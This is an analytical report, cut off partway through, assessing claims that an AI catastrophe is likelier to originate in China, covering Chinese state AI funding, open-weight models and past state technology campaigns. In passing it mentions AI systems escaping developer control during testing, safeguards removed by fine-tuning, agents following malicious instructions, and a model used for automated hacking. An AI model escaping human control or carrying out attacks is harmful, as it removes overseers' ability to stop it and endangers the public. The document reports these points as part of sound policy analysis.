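# Chinese AI Development and Catastrophic Risk: State Funding, Risk Appetite and the Record of State-Led Technology Campaigns

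## The claim that an AI catastrophe is likelier to start in China

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in both countries worry that the most capable systems could one day contribute to harm on a national or global scale, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack that spreads further than its makers intended, a financial collapse, or a system that people cannot readily stop. Most of the public debate is about how likely such events are. A smaller debate is about where they are most likely to begin, and some American analysts say China. They point to how the Chinese state funds technology, the risks its officials tolerate, the accidents its censors hide, and what happened when earlier Chinese governments forced the pace of development.

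The claim comes mainly from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then both at CNAS, made it in a May 2023 Foreign Affairs article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. Drexel and his colleague Caleb Withers included it in a longer CNAS report on AI risk, *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). The claim matters for policy because Drexel and Kelley wanted Washington to respond by restricting the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China and watching advanced laboratories for signs of trouble, as it already watches Chinese reactors and biological laboratories.

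### The argument as its authors made it

Drexel and Kelley argue that the danger of engineers accidentally causing an AI catastrophe is "most severe in China". They compare this danger to Chernobyl. During the Cold War the superpowers focused on each other's warheads, but the worst nuclear catastrophe of the period was an accident at a Ukrainian power station, caused by a flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes and made worse by the government's bungled response. Drexel and Kelley think strategists are making a similar mistake with AI, because they worry about autonomous weapons and fast-moving wars and too few of them worry about accidents.

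The argument starts from the view that Chinese people and officials see little to fear in new technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The proposed explanation is "disaster amnesia": censors suppress news of accidents, so the public cannot demand reform, and firms that cut corners face few consequences. Even the scandals that reached the newspapers, such as the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the Wenzhou train collision of 2011, led to scapegoating and reform plans but, on this account, did little for public safety.

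The authors also point to China's ambition. The government wants the country to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the authors put its spending at tens of billions of dollars a year. They add that challengers in a contest between great powers usually accept more risk than the incumbent. As examples of China rushing in the past, they cite the Great Leap Forward, the one-child policy, a commercial rocket that crashed into a town in 1996, and crumbling buildings put up abroad under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas construction programme.

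The last step in the argument is that Chinese officials risk their posts if they report bad news to their superiors, so they withhold it, and small failures have time to grow. Drexel and Kelley cite the government's four-month cover-up of SARS, the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan, and the contaminated blood trade of the 1990s, which infected at least a million people with HIV while local officials suppressed the evidence.

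In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, published by Joe Webster, Kelley said that optimism alone does not necessarily make China more dangerous. She was worried about what feeds that optimism: a loose safety culture, a drive to go where Americans hesitate, and a history of mishandling crises and then forgetting them.

*Catalyzing Crisis* condenses the same case into a section on deficient safety cultures. Drexel and Withers put funding incentives near the front, arguing that the way China funds science rewards risky approaches. They drop the one-child policy, which was not a technology project, keep the other three campaigns, and give more weight to China's recent record in space and biotechnology. In their summary, they refer to "the outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" and call this perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. Drexel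 went further in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (April 2025), calling China's deficient safety culture likely the greatest channel of catastrophic risk, despite the government's regulations. He concluded that spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own may do more good than limited safety agreements with Beijing.

### What the evidence is evidence of

The article's case rests almost entirely on analogies, which vary a good deal in quality. In 2023 it could hardly have drawn on evidence about AI developers, and it concedes that China's AI drive had not yet produced any crises.

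The Ipsos survey that both publications use measured the views of the general public, but a model's safety depends on a few thousand engineers and managers, whose views may be quite different. Drexel and Kelley cite surveys suggesting that engineers in American AI laboratories are, if anything, more safety-conscious than the public, but they offer no matching survey of Chinese engineers. The evidence for the Chinese government's appetite for risk is weaker still. It includes a remark by the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee, who praised Beijing for accepting risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians". This is one prominent insider's opinion of his government, and it does not show how a regulator would respond to a dangerous model.

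The Belt and Road example comes from investigative reporting by The Wall Street Journal on hydroelectric plants, housing and schools. Bad concrete is a real failure, but it is evidence about contractors and procurement abroad, and only weak evidence about an AI laboratory in Hangzhou. The Great Leap Forward is an even weaker comparison because it is older and differs more in kind.

The material on cover-ups is stronger evidence, at least for one part of the claim, because the incentive to hide accidents doesn't depend on the technology. If officials lose their posts for reporting bad news, they will hide an AI accident for the same reason they hid SARS. It is unclear how much they could hide, since a rogue program that spreads over the internet would also turn up on computers outside China, beyond the reach of Chinese censors.

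Drexel and Kelley also list three warnings of what an AI accident might look like: the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of share value; an experiment in which drug researchers had an AI system generate 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours; and NotPetya, the 2017 Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread to computers worldwide. None of the three began in China, so while they show that such accidents are possible, they are not evidence that one is likelier to start there.

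The premise that few people in China worry about AI danger is also out of date. In the interview, Kelley described Chinese voices on the subject as relatively few, and Drexel thought the writers who did exist seemed peripheral. By August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community viewed and discussed safety. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, even as it invested heavily in building and using AI. Drexel and Withers had already allowed for some budding safety consciousness in 2024. Such talk may not change what China does, and Kelley wondered whether China's support for international standards was all for show. But the claim now has to rest on this concern having too little effect, since it would be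 false to say that nobody in China worries.

Drexel and Kelley answer two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more readily than America does. They reply that much of the legislation only keeps companies obedient to the party and able to compete. The second is that China lags behind. They reply that people can steal, copy or clone an advanced model, tweak it and perhaps strip out its safety features. The second reply is good, but it applies to any country with capable programmers, and it doesn't rule out a catastrophe starting in the country that built the original model. Drexel and Kelley partly concede this when they write that the United States, because it pioneers new capabilities, "confronts a high risk of costly failures".

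### How large a catastrophe is

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using two words interchangeably. *Catalyzing Crisis* distinguishes them by placing crises on a scale according to how far a state can respond.

Drexel and Withers make their claim about China in terms of catastrophic risk, which they consider less speculative and closer in time than existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes large-scale loss of life or economic damage and whose effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". Such a catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response, while an emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. Existential risk is the chance of a still worse event, one that overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

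Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use a higher threshold. Their study for the research organisation RAND, which followed from a 2022 American law on global catastrophic risk, reserves that term for incidents that significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale. A banking collapse that ruined one large country could count as a catastrophe under the CNAS definition but not under RAND's. The lower, national threshold is the relevant one for the claim about China, so this report uses "catastrophe" in that sense from here on.

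The CNAS scale grades events by the state's ability to respond, so a badly governed country will have more catastrophes than a well-governed one even if both suffer the same accidents. Part of the claim about China is therefore true by definition, if one accepts that Beijing handles crises badly. The rest of the claim, about how often accidents happen, needs separate evidence.

### The Chinese developers and their open weights

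*Red Lines* (2026), by Daniel Remler of CNAS, identifies seven leading Chinese AI developers. Three are internet giants: Alibaba (e-commerce and cloud computing), which makes the Qwen models; ByteDance (social media); and Tencent (messaging and games). DeepSeek is the research arm of a hedge fund. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes GLM, both grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhipu earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises. The seventh, MiniMax, recently listed its shares in Hong Kong, as did Zhipu. The paper's summary, however, lists the search company Baidu instead of ByteDance. Remler ranks the group's best systems behind those of the American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

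These companies regularly publish their models' weights, the numbers acquired in training that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models on computers they control and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for abuse and cut off users. OpenAI has cut off accounts it linked to Chinese influence campaigns. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Remler notes that further training can remove even strong safeguards at minimal cost.

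### Splitting the claim into questions

The claim that an AI catastrophe is likelier to start in China combines several claims that can be checked separately. First, a developer must have a model capable of the harm. Then its safeguards must fail, either because the model does something nobody asked for or because a user gets past the protections. Finally, the people responsible must fail to notice or fail to contain the damage in time. Each step can be compared between China and the United States, and the results may differ from step to step.

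Drexel and Kelley's arguments support expecting weak safeguards and poor containment more than they establish dangerous capability. Funding incentives, past campaigns and industrial accidents are reasons to expect weak safeguards, and censorship and frightened officials are reasons to expect poor containment. On capability, Drexel and Kelley argue that China's drive is succeeding because the country produces around 45 percent more top-tier AI engineers than the United States and in 2021 accounted for nearly 30 percent of citations in AI journals, against 15 percent for the United States. But those figures measure talent and research output, and Drexel and Kelley concede that the United States may still lead in the most advanced technology. Weak safeguards and poor containment could lead to an AI catastrophe in China only if a dangerous capability existed there. Chernobyl is a slightly misleading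 comparison because the Soviet Union already had large reactors.

Some arithmetic helps. **Every number in the table below is invented**, and the only purpose is to show how the parts combine. The chance that a catastrophe starts in a given country in a given year is roughly

(chance that a developer there has the capability) × (chance that safeguards then fail) × (chance that nobody contains the failure).

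| Invented case | Capability | Safeguards fail | Not contained | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: ahead, careful, weights kept private | 80% | 5% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Country B: behind, careless, weights kept private | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Country B after it catches up | 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Country B: still behind, weights published | 20% | 30% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Country A: ahead, weights published | 80% | 30% | 60% | 14.4% |

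Country B is three times as bad as Country A at preventing and containing failures, but a catastrophe is slightly likelier to start in Country A because B seldom has a model that could cause one. Proving that Chinese safety culture is worse would therefore not be enough to show that a catastrophe is likelier to start in China. With these numbers, B becomes the riskier country once its chance of having such a model exceeds about 27 percent, a third of A's chance.

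However, being behind protects B only while it stays behind. Suppose both countries are certain to get the capability, A this year and B next year, and the other numbers for private weights stay the same. Over five years, A's risk is about 5 percent and B's is about 11 percent, even though B is exposed for only four of those years. A short lag therefore does little to offset a bad safety culture, though a long one might do a lot, particularly if others use the time to build defences.

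The size of the gap therefore matters, as does whether it is widening or narrowing. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Zhipu, said early in 2026 that the gap with the United States may be widening, and Remler cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that without exports of advanced chips the United States has more than ten times China's computing power. In the interview, Drexel supported chip restrictions because they limit China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, which amounts to lowering the first number in the row.

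That first number has changed for both countries. In mid-2024 Drexel and Withers judged that existing AI systems did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risks in any one field. Two years later Remler found that Chinese systems could already help with individual stages of a cyberattack, though they still needed human guidance for the complex ones. He prefers to measure what Chinese models can do rather than how far they trail American ones. That makes sense for judging whether Americans are in danger, since a model past the threshold is dangerous whichever country is ahead. But judging where a catastrophe is *likelier* to start still requires estimates for both countries.

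Open weights raise both the second and third numbers, because safeguards fail more often when users can remove them and nobody can switch off copies on thousands of private machines. In the table, this alone multiplies Country B's risk by six, putting it well above the careful leader's. The last row shows that the same decision would multiply Country A's risk by eighteen, because Country A had better safeguards and containment to lose. The decision to publish raises the risk, and any developer in any country can make it. If Chinese developers publish capable models and American ones mostly don't, that is a real difference between the countries, but it is not the lax safety culture that Drexel and his co-authors describe. Publishing also has no bearing on accidents in which a model escapes its developer's control during testing, since these happen before anyone has decided whether to publish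 it.

The word "start" is also ambiguous. Anthropic reported that a group of attackers, probably Chinese, had used its model to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. That campaign could be said to have started in China, where the attackers probably were, or in San Francisco, where the model came from. The same question would arise if a gang in a third country wrecked a power grid with a modified copy of Qwen. The table assigns each event to the developer's country, because the claim concerns the conditions under which people build AI. Counting by the user's location would give different totals.

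### Accidents and deliberate use

The hacking campaign was also deliberate. *Red Lines* differs from the earlier CNAS work in that it is not mainly about accidents. Remler describes two ways Chinese AI threatens the United States. The party-state may use the systems directly, for military planning, cyberattacks, surveillance or propaganda. Or the systems may spread around the world, so that foreigners come to depend on them and hostile groups get hold of them. He leaves uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems mostly to other researchers because it may not be unique to China, and discusses it only where weak Chinese safeguards make it worse.

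Accidents and deliberate attacks could both be real dangers, but they call for different evidence. Funding incentives, officials chasing growth and buried accident reports help explain how people cause harm that none of them wanted. They are little help in judging whether Beijing would order an attack, and an attack that went to plan would be a sign of competence. The argument by Drexel, Kelley and Withers is about carelessness, so testing it means looking mainly at accidents.

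The Chinese government does not want a Chinese model to slip out of control, which gives it and the US government something to talk about. A CNAS commentary of April 2022, a year before the Foreign Affairs article, treated AI accidents as a threat that both countries ought to reduce together. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) took a similar view in *Ahead of Beijing*, after travelling to China shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 to discuss loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Remler disagrees. He considers advocates of cooperation "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses the language of AI safety to serve state power, and he sees China's AI rules as an instrument of political control. The disagreement depends on whether those rules also make a dangerous model less likely to do harm, which can be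 checked.

When a criminal strips the safeguards from a published model, the case falls between the two. The criminal acts on purpose, but the developer did not intend this and could have tested the model more carefully or withheld the weights. The case belongs with the accidents because the failure that matters is the developer's.

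## How state money reaches AI developers and what it rewards

Drexel and Withers say that Chinese science funding rewards risky approaches, which could mean approaches that often lose money or approaches that often hurt people. A start-up that loses its investors' money usually harms nobody else, and a profitable product can be dangerous for years, so public money can encourage one kind of risk without encouraging the other. Finding out which kind Chinese funding encourages requires tracing the money from the government's plans to the firms and looking at what earns a reward along the way.

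### From the plan to the firm

The founding document of Chinese AI policy is the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). The plan designated national champions and, as Remler notes, required civilian and military researchers to share results with each other. It also called for laws, ethical norms and a system for assessing the safety of AI.

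The government had been setting up its own venture capital funds since 2005. The plan created no new source of money, and *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the change in 2017 was to direct those existing funds toward AI. Provinces and cities then wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, each hoping to become a national hub.

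Analysts disagree about how much of this effort was aimed at the most advanced systems. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing has pursued artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) from the outset. Its evidence includes the 2017 plan's reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Singer and Sheehan think China's leaders at the time thought of AI mainly in terms of specific uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. The phrase Jamestown quotes comes from a list of research topics and is weak evidence of a national goal, and the later plans are mostly about getting people to use AI.

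AI Plus is the main example. It began in 2024 as little more than a slogan, and in July 2025 Singer and Sheehan were still calling it a "policy meme". Local officials had already started setting targets, with the north-eastern province of Liaoning promising an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In August 2025 the State Council formalized AI Plus in a document that set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, made AI Plus a priority and put AI at the top of its list of frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, highlighted the plan's provisions on computing power. The government wants to pool the country's processors in one national network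 because American export controls make it hard to buy more of the best ones.

Plans like these name the sectors that should get money. Much of the money then goes through government guidance funds, which start with public money and are meant to draw private capital into favoured industries. In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up one such fund, a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national AI fund for young companies, which a state-backed firm in Shanghai manages, according to the South China Morning Post's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). Later that year the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and the finance ministry launched another, a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) venture fund for AI, chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals and other priority sectors.

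In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Leia Wang draws on interviews with investors and start-up employees in China to describe how money from the second fund reaches a company. The national fund company invests in one of three regional funds, around Beijing, the Yangtze delta or the Pearl River delta. The regional fund then invests in smaller funds, usually run by private venture capitalists, who choose the start-ups. Other investors are supposed to join at each level, so that 100 billion yuan of public money eventually brings a trillion yuan into the favoured sectors.

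Each party that handles the money adds conditions. The national funds have nominal lives of 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want visible progress before their next review. They often require companies to put some of the money back into the local economy. The private managers have their own deadlines, and more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, under which the company must buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for listing its shares. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Investors who cannot get their money back have started pursuing founders' personal assets, and some founders have ended up on a national blacklist of debtors. By Wang's account, companies often face demands for returns within three to five years, even though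 the national funds have a 20-year horizon.

In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), Luong, Arnold and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 1,741 guidance funds by early 2020, which had raised less than half of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan. Wang gives a total of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) for the end of 2024, but this includes infrastructure partnerships and measures what investors had committed rather than paid in. The state's large share of the venture market is clearer. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 55 percent of the market in 2018 and about 20 percent in 2023, and domestic private money also became scarce. In 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of the new money going into venture funds.

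### Contracts, vouchers, electricity and grants

The government also buys AI, and *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts its purchases at $5.6 billion a year. Firms that help the police expand surveillance can receive data as well as money. *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares facial recognition contracts with Chinese police agencies that came with a lot of surveillance video with those that came with little. Firms that won the data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software, because they could train on the video and reuse what they had learned.

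Local governments have more recently begun issuing computing vouchers, which pay part of the bill when an AI company rents processors in a data centre. The vouchers are typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), though Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered to cover up to 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Hangzhou, the provincial capital, sets aside 250 million yuan a year. These sums matter much more to a start-up than to a company training frontier models.

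The conditions attached to the vouchers show more about what the state rewards than the sums do. Lawfare, an American legal publication, reports that Beijing's Yizhuang development zone refunds 40 percent of a firm's computing costs if the firm uses Chinese AI chips and 30 percent if it uses others. Officials could reward safety testing in the same way, by offering a higher refund to developers who let an outside body examine their models.

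MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes a programme the planning agency began in 2021 to link the country's computing centres and move more of the work to western China, where land and electricity are cheaper. Local officials across the country took this to mean that the central government favoured data centres. They and their partners proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them far from the west, and Wang reports that many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. This is a good example of how the system fails, with many officials copying each other and wasting money on facilities that are barely used or not used at all.

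Research grants are harder to count. Beraja and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese government spent up to $10 billion on AI research and development in 2018. They put US federal investment in AI research projects during President Biden's first two years at around $6 billion. Public funding for AI research is therefore not unique to China, even if China spends more.

### What researchers have found about state investors

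The best data on where the fund money goes also come from Beraja and colleagues. Government funds often invest through layers of other funds, so the researchers followed ownership records through four layers and matched more than 90 percent of the money to operating companies. Their data cover 1,863 government funds and $912 billion of investment across all sectors. Of that, $184 billion went to 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $19 million each.

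The researchers identified AI firms by searching company registrations for words such as "robotics", "automation" and "big data", and found 1.4 million. Most of these firms have nothing to do with frontier models, so the $184 billion does not measure what the state has spent on systems that could cause a catastrophe.

Government funds were more willing than private ones to back firms that had produced little. When they received investment, privately backed firms had on average produced three times as much software as government-backed firms. The government-backed firms' output then grew faster, by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, but high percentage growth is easier from a lower base. The privately backed firms still produced more in total. The results are nonetheless evidence against the idea that officials simply hand money to their friends. In about 71 percent of the cases where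 both kinds of investor backed a firm, the government invested first, and private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm directly instead of investing through another fund.

So officials do take risks on unproven companies, but these are the ordinary risks of venture capital. The study measures output by counting software and does not cover whether the software was safe. Beraja and colleagues also caution that nobody has yet shown the returns justify the cost.

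A field experiment gives a less favorable picture. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) worked with China's leading provider of venture capital data to test whether fund managers want state money. In 2019, 688 managers each rated 20 fictional investors from 1 to 10. A program assembled the profiles at random, so investors with government ties were otherwise the same, on average, as those without. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the data company promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

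On average, the managers preferred investors without government ties. Such ties lowered an investor's rating by about a tenth of a point, which the researchers estimate is equivalent to a typical manager giving up nearly $70 million of investment. The effect is smaller than the dollar figure suggests, since the ratings had a standard deviation of two points. The dislike was strongest among the best-performing private managers and toward investors linked to the central government, whose ratings were about a third of a point lower. The researchers found no dislike of investors tied to local governments. Local officials can speed up permits and cut taxes, which may make up for their interference.

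In follow-up surveys, managers complained most about the interference. Colonnelli and colleagues note that government investors may, for political reasons, prefer projects that are less risky or pay off sooner, which is close to the opposite of what Drexel and Withers suggest. *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a summary of the experiment by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, adds that the state investors' different appetite for risk did not seem to bother managers much.

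The two studies' findings on performance partly conflict. Colonnelli and colleagues found that fund managers with some government ownership earned lower returns than private ones, while government-backed AI firms did well in the other study. But the first study measured financial returns across all sectors and the other measured software, and a government that wants an industry more than a profit might accept both results. Wang makes much the same argument about AI, that the system is inefficient at producing returns but effective at building industries.

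### Forgiven losses

One remedy for excessive caution among state investors is to stop punishing them for losing money. In January 2025 the State Council's General Office issued guidelines telling supervisors of government investment funds to tolerate normal investment risk. Supervisors were not to judge a fund solely by the profit or loss of one project or one year, and officials who had done their work properly could be spared blame when an investment failed. The guidelines also barred governments from setting up funds just to attract companies to their area, and encouraged them to relax demands for local reinvestment. Some local rules reportedly go further. Those in Guangzhou's development district let a state fund making seed or angel investments, the earliest kind, lose everything it put into a single project.

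"Tolerance for total loss" refers to the loss of the fund's own investment. If a robotics start-up goes bankrupt, the official who backed it may keep their job, but nothing in the guidelines excuses the official or the company if the robot injures someone.

The rules could still affect public safety indirectly, by changing which projects get money. **The figures in the following example are invented.** A manager chooses between a steady project and a fast one. The manager's reward is worth 1 percent of any gain, and under the old rules the punishment is worth 2 percent of any loss. The fast project also carries a 2 percent chance of causing 6 billion yuan of damage to people who have no stake in the fund.

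| Millions of yuan | Steady project | Fast project |
|---|---|---|
| If it succeeds | 70% chance of gaining 30 | 30% chance of gaining 400 |
| If it fails | 30% chance of losing 10 | 70% chance of losing 100 |
| Expected profit for the fund | 18 | 50 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 0 | 120 |
| Manager's expected payoff, losses punished | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Manager's expected payoff, losses forgiven | 0.21 | 1.20 |
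| Same, with 1% of the harm charged to the manager | 0.21 | 0 |

Under the old rules, the manager picks the steady project, even though the fast one is much better for the fund. Forgiving losses leads the manager to pick the fast project, which is bad for society because its expected harm is more than twice its expected profit. The manager ignores that harm under both sets of rules, and avoids the fast project under the old ones only because it happens to be financially risky too.

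A project's financial risk often doesn't match its risk of causing harm. A fusion company could lose all its money without hurting anybody. A copy of an existing chatbot might be a safe investment and still have hardly any safeguards. Forgiving losses makes harm more likely only where the financially risky projects are also the dangerous ones. Frontier AI may be such a case, but that needs to be shown with evidence.

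American venture capitalists face much the same payoffs. They typically keep about a fifth of the profits, lose little of their own money when a company fails, and don't pay for harm to outsiders unless a court or regulator makes them. The 2025 guidelines therefore make a Chinese state investor behave more like an investor in San Francisco. The idea of the public absorbing losses has come up in the United States too. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused a row when she suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's computing infrastructure, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* Any difference between the two countries would lie in how reliably courts, regulators and the press make companies pay for harm, which a study of funding cannot settle.

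The forgiveness also covers only the official, not a founder with a redemption clause, who may lose a home if the company misses its deadline. That gives the founder a strong reason to release a product on time and leave testing until later. If Chinese funding does weaken safety, this pressure is a more plausible cause than the generosity of state funds.

### Who pays for the frontier models

Most of this state support is meant to help young companies, and the developers whose models matter most for catastrophic risk have relied on it to very different degrees.

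Alibaba has depended least on state money. American investors helped finance its early growth, and it now pays for its Qwen models with profits from online shopping and cloud computing. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund. State money can't be the main influence on how Alibaba builds models, but the state can influence the company in other ways. In 2021, for example, regulators fined it a record 18.2 billion yuan.

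DeepSeek was funded from the profits of its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and had no outside venture investors when it released its R1 model in January 2025. After the release, the government could direct much of what DeepSeek did without owning any of it. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that the Zhejiang authorities were screening would-be investors before they could meet the company's leaders, that headhunters had been told to stay away, and that some employees had handed in their passports.

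Moonshot has relied on funding from other technology companies and private venture capital. Alibaba led a round of about $1 billion in early 2024, and Tencent invested later.

Zhipu is the clearest example of a state-funded developer. In March 2025 alone, it raised money from state-owned investors in three cities, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It also sells to state-owned enterprises. Zhipu is therefore the first place to look for evidence of whether public money weakens safety at frontier developers. Its Hong Kong listing has since brought in investors with other priorities, who may be no more patient than the state-owned ones.

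This fits the broader findings of *Full Stack*, a RAND study of China's industrial policy for AI (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The study concludes that private technology companies have driven most of the growth, and that the state has helped with research, talent, subsidised computing and promoting applications. It also found waste, for instance in how AI chips were shared out among companies. The label "state-funded" is therefore fair for China's chip industry and much of its robotics, but misleading for most of its leading language models.

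State funding shapes the market in which the frontier developers compete. Once the government names a favoured sector, local funds, private investors and founders move into it. By the middle of 2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the contest a significant waste of computing power. The price war that followed cut the price of using a model by more than 90 percent. Companies with such thin margins may spend less on safety staff and testing, which bring in no customers. But private investors helped to start the rush, and American developers race each other too, so isolating the effect of state money would take a careful comparison.

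The push for adoption may matter more. Even after R1 appeared, venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50 percent lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year before. State-owned enterprises and local governments led the adoption of DeepSeek's models, using them in their own operations partly because officials wanted to show that they were carrying out national policy. China's leaders have encouraged them to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. If an official connects a model to a power grid to meet an AI Plus target, the danger has little to do with how the developer was financed. It depends on how well the model works and how carefully the operator installs it, which adoption targets don't measure.

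### Does state funding make AI less safe?

No published study appears to have tested this. Beraja and colleagues measured software, Colonnelli and colleagues measured preferences and returns, and the CSET and RAND researchers studied whether the policy works. A proper test would compare developers with more and less state money on the same safety evaluations, adjusting for size and capability. That would be difficult with only seven leading developers.

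The little evidence there is doesn't support the theory that state funding causes weak safeguards. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts, yet DeepSeek took no state investment while it was building its reputation. One comparison proves very little, but the theory should fit the best-known Chinese developer better than this. A lack of time, staff or computing power could explain weak safeguards at a private company just as well.

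Public money also pays for some safety work in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a publicly funded institute, develops safeguards and tests models for severe risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together several Chinese institutions and presents itself as the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan say it has strong government support. There seems to be no reliable public total for government spending on safety to compare with the billions for funds and data centres.

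The American government has not spent heavily on AI safety research either. In 2023 the National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems, part of it from private philanthropists. An argument that China neglects safety because of how it funds AI would need figures for both countries. Those figures would have to include the companies' own spending, which probably makes up most of the American total.

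## Measuring whether state-led technology campaigns succeed

A state-led technology campaign is a government drive to advance a chosen technology quickly, using targets, money and political pressure. Critics of China's campaigns often call them both wasteful and threatening. They can be both, because a government can waste a lot of money on a technology and still obtain it. Whether the government obtains the technology matters most for catastrophic risk, since a developer needs a capable model before it can cause a catastrophe with one.

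Analysts generally judge a campaign by whether the government met its targets, how much of the market its companies won, whether those companies became more productive than they would have been without help, or what the campaign cost the rest of the economy. These measures can give very different results for the same campaign. Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan launched in 2015, aimed to make China a leader in ten advanced manufacturing sectors. In 2024 the South China Morning Post found that China had met more than 86 percent of the plan's 260 targets. The European Chamber of Commerce in China found clear technological leadership in only three of the ten sectors (shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars), NBC Connecticut reported.

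Both counts could be right, because the government that sets a target also decides what counts as meeting it. In *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a Rhodium Group assessment, Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) found three different measures of self-sufficiency in the plan's technical roadmap: the market share of goods made in China by any firm, the share designed and made by Chinese firms, and the share of parts that were both local and under Chinese control. An executive told them that companies had been "quietly told" that production in China could count, so the output of a foreign firm's factory in Shanghai might count toward self-sufficiency. The plan's goals also changed. MERICS notes that it began largely as a way to keep growth from stalling before China became wealthy, and only later became a drive for control of whole supply chains.

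The percentage of targets met also treats every target as equally important. China missed its target for advanced photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. For AI, that miss may matter more than dozens of successes in farm machinery.

### Ships, and what market share costs

Market share is harder to manipulate than a target, but a government can raise it by spending money. Shipbuilding is the best-documented case. Around 2000, Chinese yards built less than 10 percent of the world's ships. The government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006 to 2010 and set annual production goals of 15 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much ships can carry) by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. The yards met both goals several years early, and China overtook Japan and South Korea to become the largest producer.

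Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated the cost of China's support for shipbuilding. Nobody publishes reliable figures for the subsidies, so the researchers inferred them. They used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to estimate the costs of building ships, expanding a yard and opening a new one. Where Chinese costs fell after the policy began and the model could not otherwise explain the fall, they treated it as subsidy. They then simulated the world industry without the subsidies. This method could count anything else that lowered Chinese shipbuilding costs after 2006 as state support, although the results were similar when the researchers used Japanese and South Korean yards as a comparison group.

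China's shipbuilding subsidies totaled an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, nearly half the industry's revenue. The support raised China's world market share by 42 percent, or about 12 percentage points, while South Korea's share fell from 48 to 39 percent and Japan's from 23 to 20. About 70 percent of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that these rivals would have built.

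As an investment it was dreadful. For every 100 yuan of subsidy, Chinese shipbuilders' long-run profits rose by 18 yuan.

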